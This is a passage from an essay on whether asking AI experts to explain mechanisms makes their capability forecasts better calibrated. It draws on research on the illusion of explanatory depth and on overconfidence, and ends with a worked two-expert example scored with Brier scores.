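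Heck's narrower definition suits AI forecasting better. An engineer who says "I can explain how we train the model, but not why it succeeds at this task" knows her explanation is incomplete, so she has no illusion, and making her write it out would teach her nothing about its limits. Heck recommends formal models, which expose hidden assumptions, and preregistration, which means recording predictions before seeing the data. An AI expert does something similar when she commits to a probability for a well-defined question, because she can't later reinterpret her explanation to fit the result.

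In another reply, *Don't forget the world outside the lab*, Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues (2026) argue for a different cause, which is that researchers overestimate how far results extend beyond controlled conditions. An AI expert makes this mistake if she treats success in hacking competitions as proof that a model can break into real companies. Asking her to explain how the model solves competition tasks might not reveal the mistake, since her explanation could be excellent.

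### What "mechanism" means for a trained model

A zipper has one mechanism that a person can describe. "Explain how a coding agent finds a software flaw" could be a request for at least three different explanations:

| Meaning of "mechanism" | What the expert would explain | What getting stuck would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Internal workings | Which computations inside the network turn the program's code into a guess about the flaw | Very little about success, because nobody can explain this fully for a large model |
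| Training | Why practice on certain problems, or more computing power, makes the model better at finding flaws | That she may not know whether past progress will continue |
| Steps of the task | What the agent has to read, try, check and correct | That she may have overlooked something that could make the agent fail |

Explaining a model's training differs from citing a trend. "Scores have doubled every year" describes a pattern, which may continue for reasons the expert doesn't know. "Developers can generate more practice problems and check the answers automatically" is an explanation, and it suggests that progress should be slower on tasks whose answers a computer can't check. But an expert can make a good forecast from the pattern alone. *Understanding as Designed Projection* (Huang, 2026) notes that computational models, too, can predict and generalise while leaving questions about mechanisms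 open.

Koralus, Wang-Mascianica and Ragni (2026), in *The Scope of Inquiry and the Illusions of Low Expectations*, distinguish several achievements that people tend to confuse, such as describing data, predicting new observations and intervening successfully. They think many illusions arise when it is unclear which of these a study is meant to achieve. An organiser who uses a mechanism prompt also has to decide what it is meant to achieve. Someone designing a safeguard may need to know about internal workings, while someone who wants to know what agents will do in 2028 should ask about training and the steps of the task.

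Myers and Chater (2026), in *Is the “Theory-theory” of Understanding a Mistake?*, argue that understanding doesn't consist of theories stored in the mind. If they are right, an expert who explains a mechanism isn't describing the knowledge she uses to make forecasts. She may predict a model's behavior well even if she explains it badly, much as a cyclist can stay upright without knowing the physics.

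### The argument for mechanism prompts

Spelled out, the argument is:

1. AI experts overrate how well they can explain what produces or blocks a capability.
2. Trying to explain it lowers that rating, as it does in lay people.
3. A lower rating makes them less confident in their estimate.
4. Their confidence was too high.
5. They lose no useful knowledge in the process, and their estimates don't move further in the wrong direction.

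Each premise is plausible, but the argument needs all five. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 33%.

### Do AI experts overrate their explanations, and does explaining help?

The closest evidence that AI experts overrate their understanding is that graduates overrated theirs on topics from their own major. But an expert who already rates her understanding of a model's internal workings at 2 out of 7 has little room to lower that rating. She is more likely to overrate an explanation of what prevents a model from having a capability, because "it can't learn from experience" sounds complete, while "billions of numbers interact" is obviously an incomplete explanation of how a model works.

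Fisher and Keil also provide the best evidence that trying to explain lowers experts' ratings, since people were surprised by the limits of their own explanations. Lawson's cyclists are the main counterexample. An AI expert's rating could also rise for a worse reason, because she explains fluently. If she has given ten talks on why agents fail, she can write down the steps of her explanation from memory without checking them.

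A diagnostic question, like the ones in Rozenblit and Keil's original procedure, would make it harder for an expert to mistake a fluent explanation for understanding. The organiser could ask, "If your explanation is right, which change to the task would make the agent succeed?" An expert who can't answer has found a gap in her understanding that her explanation had hidden.

### Does feeling ignorant make an expert less confident?

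The main evidence on this point comes from the policy experiments, in which rated understanding reliably fell but positions mostly didn't change.

Even on generous assumptions, the effect would be small. Suppose explaining lowers ratings by half a standard deviation. Fernbach and colleagues' first experiment found a correlation of 0.31 between lowered ratings and lower certainty. If that correlation is entirely causal, confidence would fall by about 0.15 standard deviations. That is about 2 points if experts' stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 15 points.

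Experts who find a flaw in their explanation should become less confident in their answer only if their confidence depended on that explanation. Newton had good reason to trust his answer about the dice because he had calculated it, and the calculation would have held even if his explanation was wrong. Similarly, a forecast that extends an AI trend doesn't depend on an explanation of the trend. But an expert who says "agents will fail because they can't recover from mistakes" has based her forecast on a mechanism, so a flaw in her explanation of that mechanism is a reason to doubt the forecast.

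### Was the confidence too high?

Effects found in lay people usually hold for experts too. Experts' 90% ranges have often contained the truth about half the time, and the epidemiologists and statisticians who gave 75% ranges in April 2020 did little better. It is less clear whether the effects hold for AI experts, because the ranges in the survey for 2025 were close to calibrated, and Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that the question format also affects how overconfident experts are.

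Yaniv and Foster suggest in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that people may also give narrow ranges to be informative, rather than because they are too certain. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, a house sells for $525,000. Many people would probably prefer the estimate "$480,000 to $520,000", which misses the price, to "$200,000 to $800,000", which includes it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The case for overconfidence is overstated* says that, to their knowledge, most studies that ask for ranges don't reward people for honest ones. If experts give narrow ranges to be helpful, explaining a mechanism won't widen them, but instructions and a proper scoring rule might.

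Hu et al. report that strong learners can underestimate how well they have learned something, which they call "expert underconfidence". Those judgements concern memory, not forecasts, so the finding is only a reason to measure AI experts' confidence before trying to reduce it.

### What an expert may lose

Lowering an expert's confidence is useful only if the expert doesn't also lose good information. Meyers and colleagues suggest that the spread of a feeling of ignorance from one topic to another could be useful, because it lets someone question people's confidence without confronting them. For a panel of experts, this spread is a drawback because they may also come to feel ignorant about the subjects they know best.

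People also can't make up for missing information by doubting their own knowledge. In *The curse of knowledge when predicting others’ knowledge* (2023), people who studied a set of facts relied less on their own experience when predicting what novices would know, and that experience became less useful for predicting it. Making them rely even less on their own knowledge didn't improve their predictions, because they still lacked evidence about novices.

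When experts estimate uplift, they have to predict what novices could do with AI, and knowing the subject may not be enough. A virologist may know every step of a procedure but not where a student with a chatbot would get stuck. Explaining the procedure could make her less confident in her knowledge of virology, which was already sound, without helping her predict how students would do. The results of even a small trial with students would help her more.

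The other concern is that the direction of the change may depend on what the prompt asks the expert to explain. An expert who can't explain how a model could reach a high score may lower an estimate that was probably already too low. If the prompt instead asks what would stop the model from reaching that score, and she can't explain that, she may raise her estimate.

### "It can't" and "it soon will"

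Two invented experts answer the same question: will an AI system keep a small company's accounts for a year, without human help, by the end of 2028? The first believes that systems with the same basic designs as today's language models can't do this, and says 5%. The second expects it soon and says 90%.

When asked what blocks the capability, the first expert explains that errors build up. Even if the system gets 99% of steps right, its chance of completing 500 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. To write out the mechanism, she has to say what happens after an error, and she notices that she has assumed the system never corrects one. If it corrects nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of finishing with none is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. She raises her estimate to 20%.

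A mechanism prompt should work best in a case like this, because "current architectures can't do it" is a claim about a mechanism. But if the prompt leads her to explain the obstacle vividly and fluently, she may become surer of it and overlook ways around it, such as a separate program that checks the accounts. The organiser should therefore ask how developers might get around the obstacle, and specify whether software outside the model counts as part of a "current architecture".

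The second expert bases her 90% on the steady growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If the prompt asks about internal workings, she will get stuck, as anyone would, and if she lowered her estimate to 75% for that reason, she would be ignoring good evidence. If it asks about the steps of the task, she may think of lost receipts, suppliers who don't reply, and payments that only the owner can explain. Benchmarks rarely include such problems, so it would then be sensible to lower her estimate to 75%.

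Suppose both experts revise their estimates as described. Their average Brier scores would be:

| | Estimates | Average Brier score if it happens | Average Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before explaining | 5% and 90% | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| After explaining | 20% and 75% | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The two experts' average score improves by about 0.11 whatever the outcome, even if neither expert learned anything. When two people disagree this strongly, moving both towards the middle reduces the larger error by more than it increases the smaller one. An organiser who saw this improvement on a single disputed question could easily attribute it to the explanations. But if she had planned to use the average of the two estimates, she would have gained nothing, because that average is 47.5% both before and after the experts revise their estimates.
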